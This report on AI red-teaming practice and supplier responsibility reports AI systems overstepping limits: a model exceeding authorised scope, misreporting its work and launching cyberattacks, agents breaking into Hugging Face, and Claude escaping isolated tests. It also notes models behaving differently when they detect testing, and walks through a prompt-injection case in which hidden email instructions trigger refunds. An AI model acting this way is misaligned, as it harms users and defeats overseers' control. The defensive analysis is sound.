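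The study suggests a new scheduling risk, although it did not measure deadlines or security, and its participants, recruited through professional networks, probably knew more about AI than most. If agents halve the time needed to write the code and a manager halves the schedule to match, reviewers have to read the same amount of code in half the time. Rushed reviewers can easily overlook a missing check on refunds, because the code works without it.

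### Red teams that arrive after the build

The best evidence on late testing comes from 17 interviews that Ren and colleagues conducted in China. They used two to refine their questions, and the other 15 averaged 46 minutes. They recruited participants through professional and social networks, then asked them to suggest others. The participants' average age was 26, and more than half had less than a year of red-teaming experience.

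Red teams usually came in after developers had built the software (11 cases) and sometimes just before its public release (four cases). These 15 cases probably cover all the formal interviews. A serious finding so late in a project means expensive changes and perhaps a late product, and some managers made it clear that they did not want such a finding.

One participant worked for a company that tests other firms' AI systems. At the start of one test, his boss implied that the red team should not be too harsh. On the fifth day, the boss hinted that the red team should let the blue team (the defenders) win, because this would avoid a lot of trouble later.

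Another participant's team tested weather-prediction software and got it to produce false disaster reports with entertaining touches. Managers at first thought the reports could promote the product on social media. But the testers also got into the system and paused the weather sensors connected to it. The defenders could not repair the flaw because it was part of the system's architecture. Managers were furious and ordered the team to stop its attacks.

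It is unclear who gave this order. The participant worked for an outside testing company, and Ren and colleagues attribute the anger to "leadership" in one place and to clients in another. The order may have been reasonable if the sensors were supplying real forecasts, since a responsible manager would not want testers to switch them off. The interviews cover only the testers' side, so they cannot show whether anyone fixed the flaw afterwards.

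A third participant tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually. Early results fell short of Apple's requirements for its App Store, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Staff joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposite sides, but here the director could not solve the problem by asking the red team to be more lenient, because Apple also had to approve the app.

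### Small teams of junior people

A red team's seniority affects whether anyone acts on its findings. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers on the defending side. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in week 11 has to tell much more senior people that their design is wrong and they should delay the launch.

The red teams in Ren and colleagues' table range from four people to 50 where a size is given, although the paper describes them as consistently small. The participant with the team of 50 also described a team of four, which may have been a subgroup. Small teams can sometimes compensate with better tools. One team used ChatGPT to rewrite false stories in many versions for its attacks, and afterwards the team, rather than the defenders, began to lead the exercises.

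These findings may not apply in other settings. All the participants worked in China, and five of the 17 were university researchers, who have no product launch of their own to delay. Much of the work concerned whether a model would produce offensive or forbidden content. Ren and colleagues excluded two people who tested AI in textile factories because their work did not concern harm to users. The clearest security case, the weather software, comes from a single account.

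Finding security flaws late should still cause similar trouble, because a flaw in the architecture is hard to change whatever kind of harm it allows. Content problems may even be easier to fix late. A developer can add a forbidden word to a filter in minutes, but needs longer to change which parts of a system are allowed to pay out money.

*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026) adds only a little about organisations. The researchers interviewed 22 people who create or reuse collections of test prompts. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers left out projects on security exploits.

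One participant, a postdoctoral researcher, did not much like rewriting prompts to get past a model's safeguards because he felt the work contributed little technically. Red teaming also had low status in the Chinese interviews, though for a different reason. Less experienced people may end up doing the testing, either because companies assign it to interns or because researchers find it dull.

The difficulty of recruiting people from industry also helps explain why so little is known about deadlines. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues invited 16 people from industry to an interview and three agreed, compared with 19 of the 60 others they invited. They note that companies often do this work in confidential settings. Employees whose managers overruled them are presumably among the least free to talk.

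### The same flaw in week 2 and in week 11

Suppose the online retailer gives a team of four 12 weeks to build a new version of its assistant. They spend two weeks designing it, six building it and two connecting it to the order system and training the customer-service staff. A red team tests the assistant in week 11, and the retailer launches it at the end of week 12.

The design is flawed because a single language model reads strangers' emails and can refund any order, so anyone who takes control of the model through an email can also take money. A safer design separates the two jobs. The model only fills in a form with an order number and a reason from the email. Ordinary code then checks that the order belongs to the sender, that nobody has already refunded it and that the refund meets the retailer's rules.

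The table gives rough estimates of the work needed to change the design, in person-weeks (one person working for one week).

| Work | Found in week 2 | Found in week 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Redraw the design | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Build the form and the refund rules | 3 | 3 |
| Replace code that relied on the old design | 0 | 5 |
| Test the replies again and retrain customer-service staff | 0 | 2.5 |
| Repeat the red-team test | 0 | 1 |
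| Total | 3.5 | 12 |

In week 2, the change takes four people less than a week, and they can probably still launch on time if they drop a minor feature. In week 11, it takes them at least three weeks, so the launch moves to week 15 or later.

The flaw is equally dangerous whether a test finds it in week 2 or week 11. But if the product manager thinks removing it is worth eight person-weeks of work, the team will fix it in week 2 and leave it in week 11, when the fix would take more work than that, even if everyone is honest and careful.

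Ren and colleagues attribute some of the resistance to sunk costs, meaning money and effort already spent. These should not affect the decision, since the retailer cannot recover them. In this example, however, none of the 12 person-weeks have been spent yet. A manager who refuses to spend them may be choosing reasonably among bad options, and the mistake was to schedule the first test as late as week 11.

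The manager also has options besides a full repair. The team could launch on time and have staff pay refunds by hand. This might take a day to arrange and would remove most of the danger, though it would disappoint a manager who had promised automatic refunds. The team could instead put a filter in front of the flawed design, which would protect the launch date but still leave the model with permission to pay refunds. Or it could launch with the flaw and promise to repair it later, though by then the team may have another project with its own deadline.

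### Looking for flaws before the build

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that testing only what developers have already built misses the original purpose of a red team, which was to question a plan before anyone carried it out. They divide a system's life into seven stages, from inception to retirement, and want the red team involved in all of them. At inception, the team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all, how an attacker could exploit the system, and what the system must never do.

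A threat-modelling session could raise these questions in week 2. The retailer's managers would probably say that the assistant must never pay a refund just because an email tells it to. Someone would then have to point out that nothing in the design prevents it from doing so.

Suppose the session takes one person-week. Finding the flaw in the session rather than in week 11 saves 8.5 person-weeks, so the session is worth holding if it has more than about a 12% chance of finding a flaw like this one. This assumes that the team would otherwise find and repair the flaw late. If the team would instead have launched with the flaw, the session saves less labour but may prevent a fraud.

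The team may not get even that modest chance, because all the threat-modelling methods that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues tried missed this kind of flaw. Asking directly what the assistant must never do might work better, but Majumdar and colleagues argue for their approach without testing it. The team also needs to ask the question again if plans change, for example if the product manager decides in week 6 that the assistant should issue gift vouchers as well.

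*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) similarly recommends that companies developing the most advanced models do risk-management work before the final training run, to make that work less burdensome. Retraining a large model costs far more than rewriting a refund tool, so these companies have even more reason to start early.

### Tests that run throughout the project

Some weaknesses appear only once the system works, and automated tests can find these before week 11. As soon as the retailer's assistant can read emails, perhaps in week 4, the team could send it 200 emails with hidden instructions every night and count the undeserved refunds it issues in a copy of the order system. If the count jumps from three to 20, the engineers learn the next morning that one of the previous day's changes probably made the assistant less secure. The same tests can continue after launch, in case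 the supplier changes the model.

OpenAI works in a similar way. According to its *How we measure alignment*, when staff find a way a model fails, they often turn it into a fixed set of tasks and repeat these on later models. The tests check, for example, whether an agent exceeds its permissions or exposes sensitive data.

OpenAI acknowledges that fixed tests have several limits. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, and newer models may detect tests that earlier ones could not distinguish from real use. In one study, models that often reasoned about being tested respected warnings more in real use than in comparable tests, contrary to the researchers' expectations. But models that scored better on the tests also tended to do better in real use. Such a test may therefore be more reliable for comparing two versions of an assistant than for predicting how often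 either will fail.

That research is about models misbehaving on their own. An outside attacker adds another difficulty, because they can invent an email that is not among the 200. A perfect score after several weeks may only mean that the team has adjusted the assistant to those emails.

Ready-made collections of attacks may not suit the retailer either. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed 22 people, 19 of whom worked on single prompts instead of longer conversations. One interviewee complained that many attack methods capture only a narrow range of behaviour. The retailer's test has to include the email, the order system and the refund tool, so the team would probably have to write much of it itself.

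In the Chinese study by Ren and colleagues, 11 of the 15 red teamers asked had high hopes for automated tools but did not rely on the existing ones, which they described as inaccurate, weak or unsuitable. They often had to judge whether a text was harmful, which can depend on context and tone. A program can check much more easily whether the assistant has paid a refund, so automation should work better in this case.

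### A reviewer who can delay the launch

Early and repeated tests inform managers, but managers under pressure can ignore the results. One remedy is to require a review before launch by someone who doesn't report to the product manager and can delay the release.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes the stages the company's models currently go through before release. A model starts in research, where it runs in closed environments. It may then move to internal deployment, where OpenAI's employees use it for practical work, and finally to external deployment, where customers can use it. Staff evaluate the model and its safeguards at each stage, and the model needs a safety review to advance. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases.

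A review before employees start using a model can find problems well before they could delay a public launch. The retailer could do this on a small scale by reviewing the assistant and then letting its own staff use it with invented orders in week 8.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends the safeguards a model needs. The company's leadership can approve or reject these recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees the decisions. The November document also mentions the group and the committee, but says only that the group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient.

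OpenAI has stopped at least one launch at a very inconvenient time. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. OpenAI's annual developer conference, DevDay, was the next day.

The Citizen's *OpenAI halts GPT‑6.1 Astra launch over safety flaws as FTC opens probe* reports that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the launch was halted because the model did not reliably stay within what users had authorised and did not report well enough on its work. The article adds that the UK's AI Security Institute had found that the model went wrong, and launched simulated cyberattacks on its own, more often than earlier models.

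This is good evidence that a company can stop a launch at the last moment, but weaker evidence that a review will do so in ordinary circumstances. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July, and more incidents had come to light since, so releasing a model with known problems would have been unusually risky for OpenAI's reputation. The public also hears about models that fail a review, but seldom about models that pass despite a weakness.

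OpenAI also has specialist safety staff and other models to sell in the meantime. A retailer may have nobody who can judge the assistant except the people who built it. It could hire an outside tester, but in both Chinese cases where managers wanted the defenders to win, the testers came from outside firms. The retailer could make the review more than advice by deciding in advance to keep the refund tool off until the tester's report has gone to someone above the product manager.

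### Box-ticking and evasion

Some people object that teams will learn to pass required reviews without becoming any safer. The most direct evidence comes from an engineer at a Chinese e-commerce company, who told Ren and colleagues that the company would "aim to be the second least" compliant in AI safety. The engineer reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the company out because violations were common, and that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience, so the company put its shareholders first.

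Two other participants worked from lists of forbidden words. One received a list of about four to five thousand terms and wrote prompts to see whether a government chatbot would repeat any of them. The other worked on a four-person team at a social media company. Each member monitored part of a list, and the team discussed only the words assigned to it. A model can avoid every word on such a list and still cause harm with other words.

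For the retailer, the equivalent would be a form on which the team states whether the assistant has a filter against prompt injection. The team could answer yes in week 11 even if the model could still refund any order. A better requirement would be that a tester sends a set number of malicious emails and none results in a payment. This is harder to meet without making the assistant more secure, although a team could still choose a tester who is not very good.

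A company can also evade a review without cheating on the test. It might call the launch a pilot so that the review does not apply yet, then gradually extend the pilot to all its customers. It can also pressure the tester, as the boss did on the fifth day. None of the interview studies shows how often companies do these things.

The evidence does not show that reviews are useless either. One participant in the Chinese interviews tested a psychological therapy system. Its team regarded it as their duty to arrange for a counsellor to see users who showed signs of serious distress, and did so. Ren and colleagues did not compare companies with and without a required review. The e-commerce company might have done even less with no rules, since coming second to last still requires doing more than one competitor.

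Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes "performative" unless someone records each problem, decides how serious it is, fixes it and checks that the fix has not caused another. If the same flaw appears in three reports in a row, the company is probably red teaming for show.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing certain training runs on their most advanced models. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence of the kind used in aviation and nuclear power. But OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. Until they are, a long document, like a short form, may reassure managers more than it should.

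Others doubt whether the company's own reviews are enough. California has sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general alleges that the company's culture puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has ruled on the allegation yet. In the same week, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside organisations that will assess its models and safeguards, with access to some of the internal material its own researchers use.

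Outside assessors are harder to pressure than junior employees, but the company still controls some of what they see and publish. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomes OpenAI's agreements with four outside evaluators but argues that they fall short of an earlier promise by Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, to give evaluators the same access as employees. One of the four, Apollo Research, will place six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including evidence for its conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any removals affect what readers can conclude.

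The retailer could adopt a version of that last rule at almost no cost. If the product manager wanted to launch against the reviewer's advice, the reviewer would first tell the chief executive about the flaw and anything the team had refused to let the reviewer test.

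## Buying models and security tools from suppliers

Before launch, a reviewer at the online retailer can inspect the assistant's instructions, code and refund tool, but not how the supplier trained the language model. A company that buys a model therefore has to trust the supplier for part of the model's security. The company still controls much of the system around the model, but a defence there can be missing because either the company or the supplier assumed the other had provided it.

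### What a buyer can and cannot defend

The supplier chooses the model's training data, decides how much to train it to resist injected instructions, and releases updates. If someone has planted a backdoor through that data, the buyer has almost no way to find out, because the model behaves normally until an input contains the trigger.

The supplier also has to keep its customers' data apart. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (Eykholt, Kirat and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at IBM attacked two proprietary agent products in 2025 to find their weaknesses. In one, a platform for building agents, files stayed in storage between sessions. One user might therefore have been able to read another's files, a flaw that the platform's customers could not have fixed.

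The retailer controls its own logs, the assistant's permissions, the data the assistant can reach and any extra filters. Permissions and data limits work even when the model follows an attacker's instructions. For example, if the assistant can look up only the orders of the customer who wrote the email, an injected request for someone else's address fails.

How much the buyer controls depends on the type of service it buys. With software as a service, it gets a finished product. With platform as a service, it gets access to a model and builds its own application, as the retailer did with its assistant. With infrastructure as a service, it rents computers and runs its own model. If the retailer trains its fraud model on rented computers, it has to defend that model almost entirely by itself.

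Microsoft recommends that organisations start with finished products, which leave them the least to design and secure, and build custom models only if they have deep expertise. The advice is sensible for a company without specialists, though Microsoft sells such products. The risks of finished products include dependence on the provider's safety systems and little insight into the model's behaviour, according to the *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security. With a finished assistant, the retailer might have nowhere to add its check for a manager's approval except in its own order system.

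### Microsoft's division of work at the retailer

Suppose the retailer's supplier is Microsoft, which divides an AI system into three layers: the platform (the model and the computers that run it), the application (the program that connects the model to data and tools) and usage (what people do with it). For a platform service, Microsoft secures the platform and the customer handles most of the rest. The last column of the table shows how each task could still go undone.

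| Task | Who does it, according to Microsoft | What each side might assume |
|---|---|---|
| Filter malicious instructions out of emails | Both: the platform filters harmful inputs, and the customer validates inputs | The other side's filter will catch them |
| Inspect what passes between the model and the refund tool | The customer | The retailer thinks the platform's filter covers its tools |
| Limit which orders the assistant can read | The customer | The retailer keeps a connector's standard settings because it thinks the supplier chose safe ones |
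| Switch on optional controls | The customer | The supplier thinks customers will enable what they need, and the retailer thinks everything is already on |
| Tune the model and connect it to the application | Shared | Each side tests its own part, and nobody tests them together |

The first task is the most confusing. Microsoft's overview of the three layers calls for a platform safety system that filters out harmful instructions, including jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards), and says Microsoft's platform service has one built in. But Microsoft's training page *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists prompt injection among the risks that customers need to address themselves, through input validation, access controls and monitoring.

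The two pages are compatible, since two filters are better than one and Microsoft can't know that the retailer's managers never approve refunds by email. But an engineer who had read only the overview could reasonably conclude that Microsoft handles injected instructions.

CoSAI describes a similar case in which a prompt injection gets past a chatbot's safeguards and exposes personal data from a connected database. It holds four parties accountable for different failures. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting its known weaknesses. The platform provider is responsible for keeping customers' systems separate, which limits how far the damage spreads. The application developer should have checked the inputs and kept the chatbot away from the data. The organisation that deployed the chatbot should have classified the data, decided what the chatbot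 could reach and prepared for incidents. The retailer built its own assistant, so it is both the developer and the deployer.

CoSAI's guiding principle is that each component should have exactly one accountable party, but its own tables break this rule. For a platform service, the tables list the company using the service as accountable for what users type, but mark accountability for documents the system retrieves as "shared". If a retailer runs an assistant on such a service, it alone is accountable for a hidden instruction in a complaint that a shopper types, but it shares accountability with the platform provider when the assistant retrieves the same instruction from a stored document, so each can still blame the other.

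Even specialists can misunderstand how work is divided between them and their suppliers. In July 2026 Anthropic blamed a "misunderstanding" with its testing supplier after Claude reached the internet from tests that were supposed to be cut off from it, according to ITPro's *Anthropic joins OpenAI in admitting loss of control in cybersecurity tests*.

### How far buyers rely on suppliers

In the 2020 interviews by Kumar and colleagues, many security analysts expected the algorithms in toolkits such as TensorFlow and PyTorch to be secure against attacks on models. The researchers thought this might be a habit from ordinary software, where analysts assume that a library from Google or Facebook has already been tested for security. One respondent, whose organisation used machine learning as a service, expected the provider to supply robust algorithms and platforms.

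The same organisations named the attack that would affect them most. None chose an attack on the machine-learning supply chain, a malicious provider or a flaw in the software their systems depend on. Because they could pick only one attack, they may still have worried about suppliers. Four chose models with backdoors, which can come from a supplier.

More recent interviews suggest that buyers know they are relying on trust but see no alternative. McCormack, Huyskes and colleagues (2025), in *Trust and Transparency in AI*, interviewed 15 people in Ireland and the UK whose organisations used AI in their core business. Ten said they had to put blind faith in other companies' compliance. One explained that their company could test its own security, but even visiting a supplier's data centre would not show whether the supplier was secure. The company therefore could not assure its clients that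 its AI systems were secure.

Only that one participant made the point about clients, though it would apply to any company that sells a service built on someone else's model. The ten were talking about compliance in general, which includes fairness and data protection. The researchers also recruited participants through their own professional networks and interviewed no machine-learning engineers, who might have known of ways to test a purchased model.

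*S3C2 Summit 2025-09* (Rahman, Acar and colleagues, 2026) describes a one-day meeting in the United States in September 2025, where ten practitioners from eight companies discussed the security of software supply chains. They found it hard to choose outside models they could trust. Their teams often relied on agreements between companies and on internal checks, and also considered where the data would be, whether the supplier followed the rules and whether the lawyers approved. Of these, only the internal checks could show how often a model obeys malicious instructions in an email. These companies were actively working on software security, so an ordinary retailer probably checks less.

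Suppliers also rely on their customers for security. The agent-building platform that IBM's team tested had few security restrictions, because its designers assumed that users would add safeguards before putting an agent into production. The developers of the other product, an assistant that fixes bugs in software projects on GitHub, told Eykholt and colleagues that anyone who tagged a bug report for the assistant was consenting to everything it then did. But an attacker can hide instructions in a bug report that the assistant will read and the person tagging the report won't see.

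The assistant's developers also trusted the company's existing cloud systems, which had hosted other applications before. Monitoring on those systems did not flag the attack because the commands came from a trusted internal service. These two products show that a company's formal review process can miss such assumptions, but two cases are too few to establish how common the assumptions are.

### From security questionnaire to renewal

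Large companies usually vet a new supplier in several steps, and each step can lead the company to adopt a defence or prevent it from doing so. Suppose the retailer is choosing a language model for its assistant.

The retailer starts with a security questionnaire. If it wrote the questions for ordinary software, they will cover encryption, passwords and backups, and a supplier can answer them all well but still sell a model that follows instructions hidden in white text in an email. Adding "Do you protect against prompt injection?" would not help much, since almost any supplier can say yes. The retailer would learn more by asking how often attacks succeeded, in how many attempts, against which version of the model, and whether the attackers knew about the defences.

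CoSAI suggests that companies ask suppliers for documents instead of assurances. A model provider should supply at least red-team results, a model card (a description of the model's origins, test results and intended uses), documentation of the training data, tests for bias and a list of software components. A platform provider should supply its deadlines for responding to incidents, an independent auditor's report and a summary of a penetration test.

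A buyer's security questionnaire for suppliers can also delay or block the purchase of a defence. A five-person company that sells a good email filter may not have time to answer 200 questions, while a large supplier keeps a set of answers ready. If the purchasing department takes four months to approve the filter, the buyer's AI assistant runs without it for that time.

A contract with a supplier can settle who repairs a flaw, how quickly, and who pays for the damage. CoSAI recommends writing the division of responsibilities into the contract, and notes that its own framework sets no penalties. A supplier may limit its liability, for example to one year's fees. If a retailer pays $60,000 a year and an attack costs it $3 million, the supplier would then bear at most 2% of the loss, even if better training would have prevented the attack.

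A retailer usually cannot pass responsibility to its supplier when customers complain. CoSAI cites a Canadian case in which Air Canada had to pay a customer $812.02 after its chatbot misstated the airline's bereavement policy, even though no attacker was involved.

One of the most useful contract terms might be 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model. A retailer that uses the model to handle refund emails, for example, could run its test emails against the new version and delay the switch if undeserved refunds increased. The contract may also forbid the retailer to attack the service, in which case its red team needs written permission before testing.

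Audit rights let the buyer inspect the supplier or send someone else to do it. Inspection has limits, as shown by the participant who doubted the value of visiting data centres. Kumar and colleagues proposed a more specialised version, based on the "transparency centres" where companies such as Kaspersky and Huawei let visitors examine their source code. A centre for machine learning could attest that a service meets basic security objectives. But reading code reveals little about how a trained model will respond to an email, so the right to attack a test copy would probably be more useful to the retailer.

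Many buyers accept a report from an auditor paid by the supplier. Two of the 15 people McCormack and colleagues interviewed mentioned financial pressure on auditors to approve. Auditors had sometimes discussed problems with the company they were auditing before issuing the official report. The company can then fix a problem early, but it can also keep the problem out of the record.

A supplier that passes goes on the approved list, and other departments can buy from it without repeating the process. This saves time and gives suppliers a reason to meet the standard. But products can change after approval. A supplier that the retailer approved for its help-desk software might later add an AI feature that reads every email, and nobody would send a new questionnaire. Some companies at the 2025 meeting avoided this by blocking or tightly limiting the connectors that give agents access to internal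 systems, whoever made them.

At renewal, the retailer knows more than it did at the start. It can count the undeserved refunds, check whether the supplier gave notice of changes, and threaten to leave. It loses this opportunity if the contract renews automatically or the purchasing department negotiates only the price. Asking about security may not achieve much by itself. One participant in McCormack and colleagues' study said customers had become more interested in security, but their company's model and security systems had not changed. The participant saw little risk of attack, so may have thought no change was necessary.

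### Small buyers and the cost of leaving

Large buyers can threaten suppliers with a loss of business in a way that small buyers cannot. Tom's Hardware reports that Meta paused its contracts with Mercor, a company that recruits people to give feedback on AI, after hackers broke into Mercor's systems. A supplier would notice losing a customer like Meta, but it might not notice if the retailer paused its $60,000 contract, and the retailer would be left without an assistant.

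A small buyer may have to accept a supplier's standard terms and focus on choosing a model that resists attacks well. Shared requirements could also help, because a supplier could prepare the documents on CoSAI's list once and give them to every customer. CoSAI says its framework will streamline purchasing and speed up sales, but gives no measurements to support this.

Some suppliers will cooperate without being forced. One participant in the Irish and British interviews said that when a provider explains its system openly, the client can ask for changes or for more steps where a person decides. The retailer, for example, could ask the supplier to let staff approve large refunds.

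Changing suppliers is harder once a company has built a product on one supplier's model. Suppose a rival's model would reduce the retailer's fraud losses by $50,000 a year, but moving the assistant would cost $120,000 because engineers would have to rewrite its instructions, reconnect its tools and repeat the tests. The retailer would need almost two and a half years to recover that cost. By then both suppliers will probably have replaced their models several times, and the rival's advantage may have disappeared, so staying could be the right decision even though the rival's model is safer now. If the retailer had compared the two models before building the assistant, it could have had the safer one without paying for a move.

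The retailer can make it easier to switch suppliers by keeping its defences outside the supplier's product. Its check for a manager's approval is ordinary code in front of the refund tool and works with any model, as does its collection of test emails. If the retailer relies on a filter built into the supplier's platform, it will have to find and test a replacement when it switches.

### Staff who go around the process

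These checks take time, and staff under pressure may not wait. Suppose approval takes ten weeks and the customer-service department has 3,000 unanswered emails. A manager could pay for an AI writing tool with a company card and connect it to the shared mailbox the same afternoon. The retailer would then have a second system that reads emails from strangers. Nobody in purchasing would have seen its terms, and the security team would not know to monitor it.

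CoSAI calls this "shadow AI" and attributes it to unclear boundaries between security staff, business departments and suppliers. It makes the buyer accountable for finding such tools, for example by tracking departments' subscriptions and monitoring network traffic to AI services. It also recommends criteria for when a tool needs formal governance, such as how much people use it, how sensitive the data is and how important the task is.

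The retailer could use such criteria to approve simple purchases faster. A tool that rewords public product descriptions might get approval in two days, while anything that connects to the mailbox would go through the full process. Staff would have less reason to avoid a quick process, and the security team would have more time for risky purchases. A technical block on new connections to the mailbox would also stop the impatient manager, but someone must be able to lift it quickly because a security filter needs the same access.

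Some purchases don't require formal approval. The practitioners at the 2025 meeting said that developers made most decisions about which outside software components to use, and security teams stepped in only when a scanning tool flagged a concern. Such a tool reports known flaws in a component, but it doesn't assess whether an agent should have access to refunds.

### Ready-made defences and default settings

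Companies could solve some of the problems with bought models by buying defences too. The practitioners Mink and colleagues interviewed wanted defences built into their usual tools but knew of none. One participant thought that mentioning defences in a popular toolkit such as TensorFlow would make more people aware of them.

In 2020, Kumar and colleagues listed three existing tools for testing models against attacks, and noted that TensorFlow's own guidance linked to such tools. These practitioners had evidently not seen the link. A defence that is on by default would not depend on anyone reading the guidance. The tools also mostly found weaknesses, which an engineer would still have had to fix.

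Platforms now include some defences of this kind. Microsoft has built safety systems into its Azure OpenAI Service, on which customers build applications, and into finished products such as Security Copilot. Customers still have to build a safety system for their own application that inspects the content sent to the model and the model's exchanges with tools and data sources. Microsoft sells a service, Azure AI Content Safety, that can do part of this. Some of the built-in controls depend on the service tier, and Microsoft makes customers responsible for "enabling controls" in their own systems. The retailer therefore gets a general filter with the platform, but its engineers have to add protection for the refund tool.

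It is harder to establish how many customers take that extra step. IANS's 2026 figure for prompt-injection defences is a poor guide to the use of optional controls, because the CISOs may have differed on whether to count a platform's built-in filter.

Users can also get the settings wrong. OpenClaw is an open-source assistant that runs on the user's computer and can operate programs there. Eykholt and colleagues examined the February 2026 version and found many defences, including a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. But the assistant's main session ran outside the sandbox by default. Users could restrict it with lists of permitted actions, but these applied at several levels, with complicated rules about which took priority. A user could weaken the protection by mistake, and an audit might miss it because the settings were still valid.

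Eykholt and colleagues conclude that developers need "plug-and-play" tools, such as a secure sandbox they can add with a simple call from their own code. Such tools would suit Mink and colleagues' participants well. They would help most with problems that are the same at every company, such as confining the code an agent runs. A sandbox cannot determine whether a refund is deserved, because that depends on the retailer's rules and records.

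Small companies might also benefit if someone else did the vetting. Participants at the 2025 meeting wanted large platforms such as Google or GitHub to publish sets of audited open-source libraries. But Rahman and colleagues report that participants were often unsure how far to trust lists compiled by third parties. A vetted set would reduce a small company's work, but the company would still rely on someone else's judgement.

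A security tool also comes from a supplier and may need a lot of access. If the retailer buys an email filter, the supplier's software will read every customer's message. Hackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, a third-party open-source tool. The retailer should therefore put a filter through the same process it uses for buying a model, and test it on its own emails before signing. It should also decide who will read the alerts, since practitioners at the meeting already felt overwhelmed by alerts from their existing scanners.

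### The intrusion at Anthropic

A company can know a great deal about AI security and still be vulnerable through the ordinary software it buys. In October 2026 the security start-up Cathedral reported to Anthropic that it had got into the company's business systems, as part of a programme in which Anthropic pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's researchers tried to hack Anthropic for a few days without success. Cathedral's AI agents then got in within 12 hours through flaws in other companies' business software. The agents reached meeting transcripts, information about salaries and job offers, and internal messages.

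Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a "limited set" of sales, human resources and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached its source code or model weights. Anthropic's monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral's report, and the company cut off the access the same day.

The two companies' accounts differ in emphasis. One stresses that AI agents succeeded where people had failed. According to Inc. Russia, which draws on The Washington Post, Anthropic explains that the researchers spent those days attacking its own software and only then turned to outside tools. The agents may therefore have succeeded partly because they had an easier target. If so, the suppliers' software was the weak point, and skilled people might also have got in through it.

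Anthropic and Cathedral also disagree about Cathedral's conduct. Anthropic says that Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by not disclosing everything it did inside the systems. Cathedral says that it minimised its access to data, in line with industry practice. Both companies have commercial reasons for their version. Cathedral sells cybersecurity services and had recently won contracts with three US federal agencies, while Anthropic was preparing to go public.

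Alex Stamos, the CISO of the AI start-up Cognition, reviewed Cathedral's findings and called them serious. He said that connecting outside applications to company systems was an acute problem for the whole industry, but that the report revealed a gap in how Anthropic dealt with its software suppliers and that Anthropic could have done better.

Nobody attacked a model in this case, so a filter against injected instructions would not have helped. The case still matters for the retailer's assistant, whose best defence is to check the order system for a manager's approval before issuing a refund. If the retailer bought that system and it has a similar flaw, an attacker could enter a false approval and the refund would go through.

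Anthropic could not repair its suppliers' software, so it switched off the affected services and restored them only after the suppliers confirmed that they had closed the gaps. The retailer could do the same with the assistant and have staff answer emails for a week, but it could hardly switch off its order system without closing the shop. It would need to agree on a deadline for urgent repairs with the order system's supplier before signing the contract.

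## Whether laws, standards and company-wide programmes change practice

Requirements from outside a team strongly influence what people who build models learn about security. The practitioners in Mink and colleagues' 2023 study mostly learned what they were required to learn for their projects, clients, training or degrees, which almost never included attacks on models.

Several participants' only contact with security was basic compliance training. A few had taken specialised courses, such as the general certificate CompTIA Security+ or a banking accreditation, often because a client or a government agency required it. One engineer had earned certificates to convince big clients that the company took data privacy seriously.

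The certificates may well have convinced the clients, but the engineer still misunderstood how an evasion attack works. The clients could not have asked for a better certificate, because Mink and colleagues knew of none that covered such attacks.

### How a requirement becomes a task or a document

Suppose the company that processes the online retailer's card payments adds a contract clause requiring any AI system that can issue refunds to have protection against prompt injection.

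The retailer's compliance manager could take the clause to the AI engineer, who would say the assistant needs the check for a manager's approval. The product manager would then give the engineer two weeks to build it, pay an outside tester to attack it, and send the results to the payment company.

The compliance manager could instead add a sentence to the AI policy, send all 400 employees a half-hour online course and sign the payment company's form, without speaking to the AI engineer. The manager may even be signing honestly, since the supplier's model has some built-in protection.

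The course takes 200 working hours in total, or about five person-weeks, while the engineer needs two weeks to build the check. But the course takes only half an hour of each employee's time, so it delays no project, whereas the engineer's two weeks come out of one team's schedule, perhaps just before a launch.

If the payment company accepts a signature, the retailer will probably provide nothing more. If it asks for test results, the retailer has to give someone the time and money to produce them.

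Precise requirements, however, become outdated. A clause that named a particular filter would still bind the retailer after attackers had learned to get past it. Lawmakers and standards bodies therefore tend to write general requirements, which stay relevant for longer but are easier to satisfy with a document.

### The EU AI Act

The main official texts differ in whom they bind, and several do not yet bind anyone.

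| Text | Whom it binds | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15: security of high-risk systems | Providers of those systems | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 4: staff knowledge of AI | Providers and deployers of AI systems | In force, but weaker since July 2026 |
| AI Act, Articles 53 and 55: general-purpose models | Providers of those models | In force since August 2025 |
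| European standard EN 304 223 | Nobody, unless a contract or another rule adopts it | Published in December 2025 |
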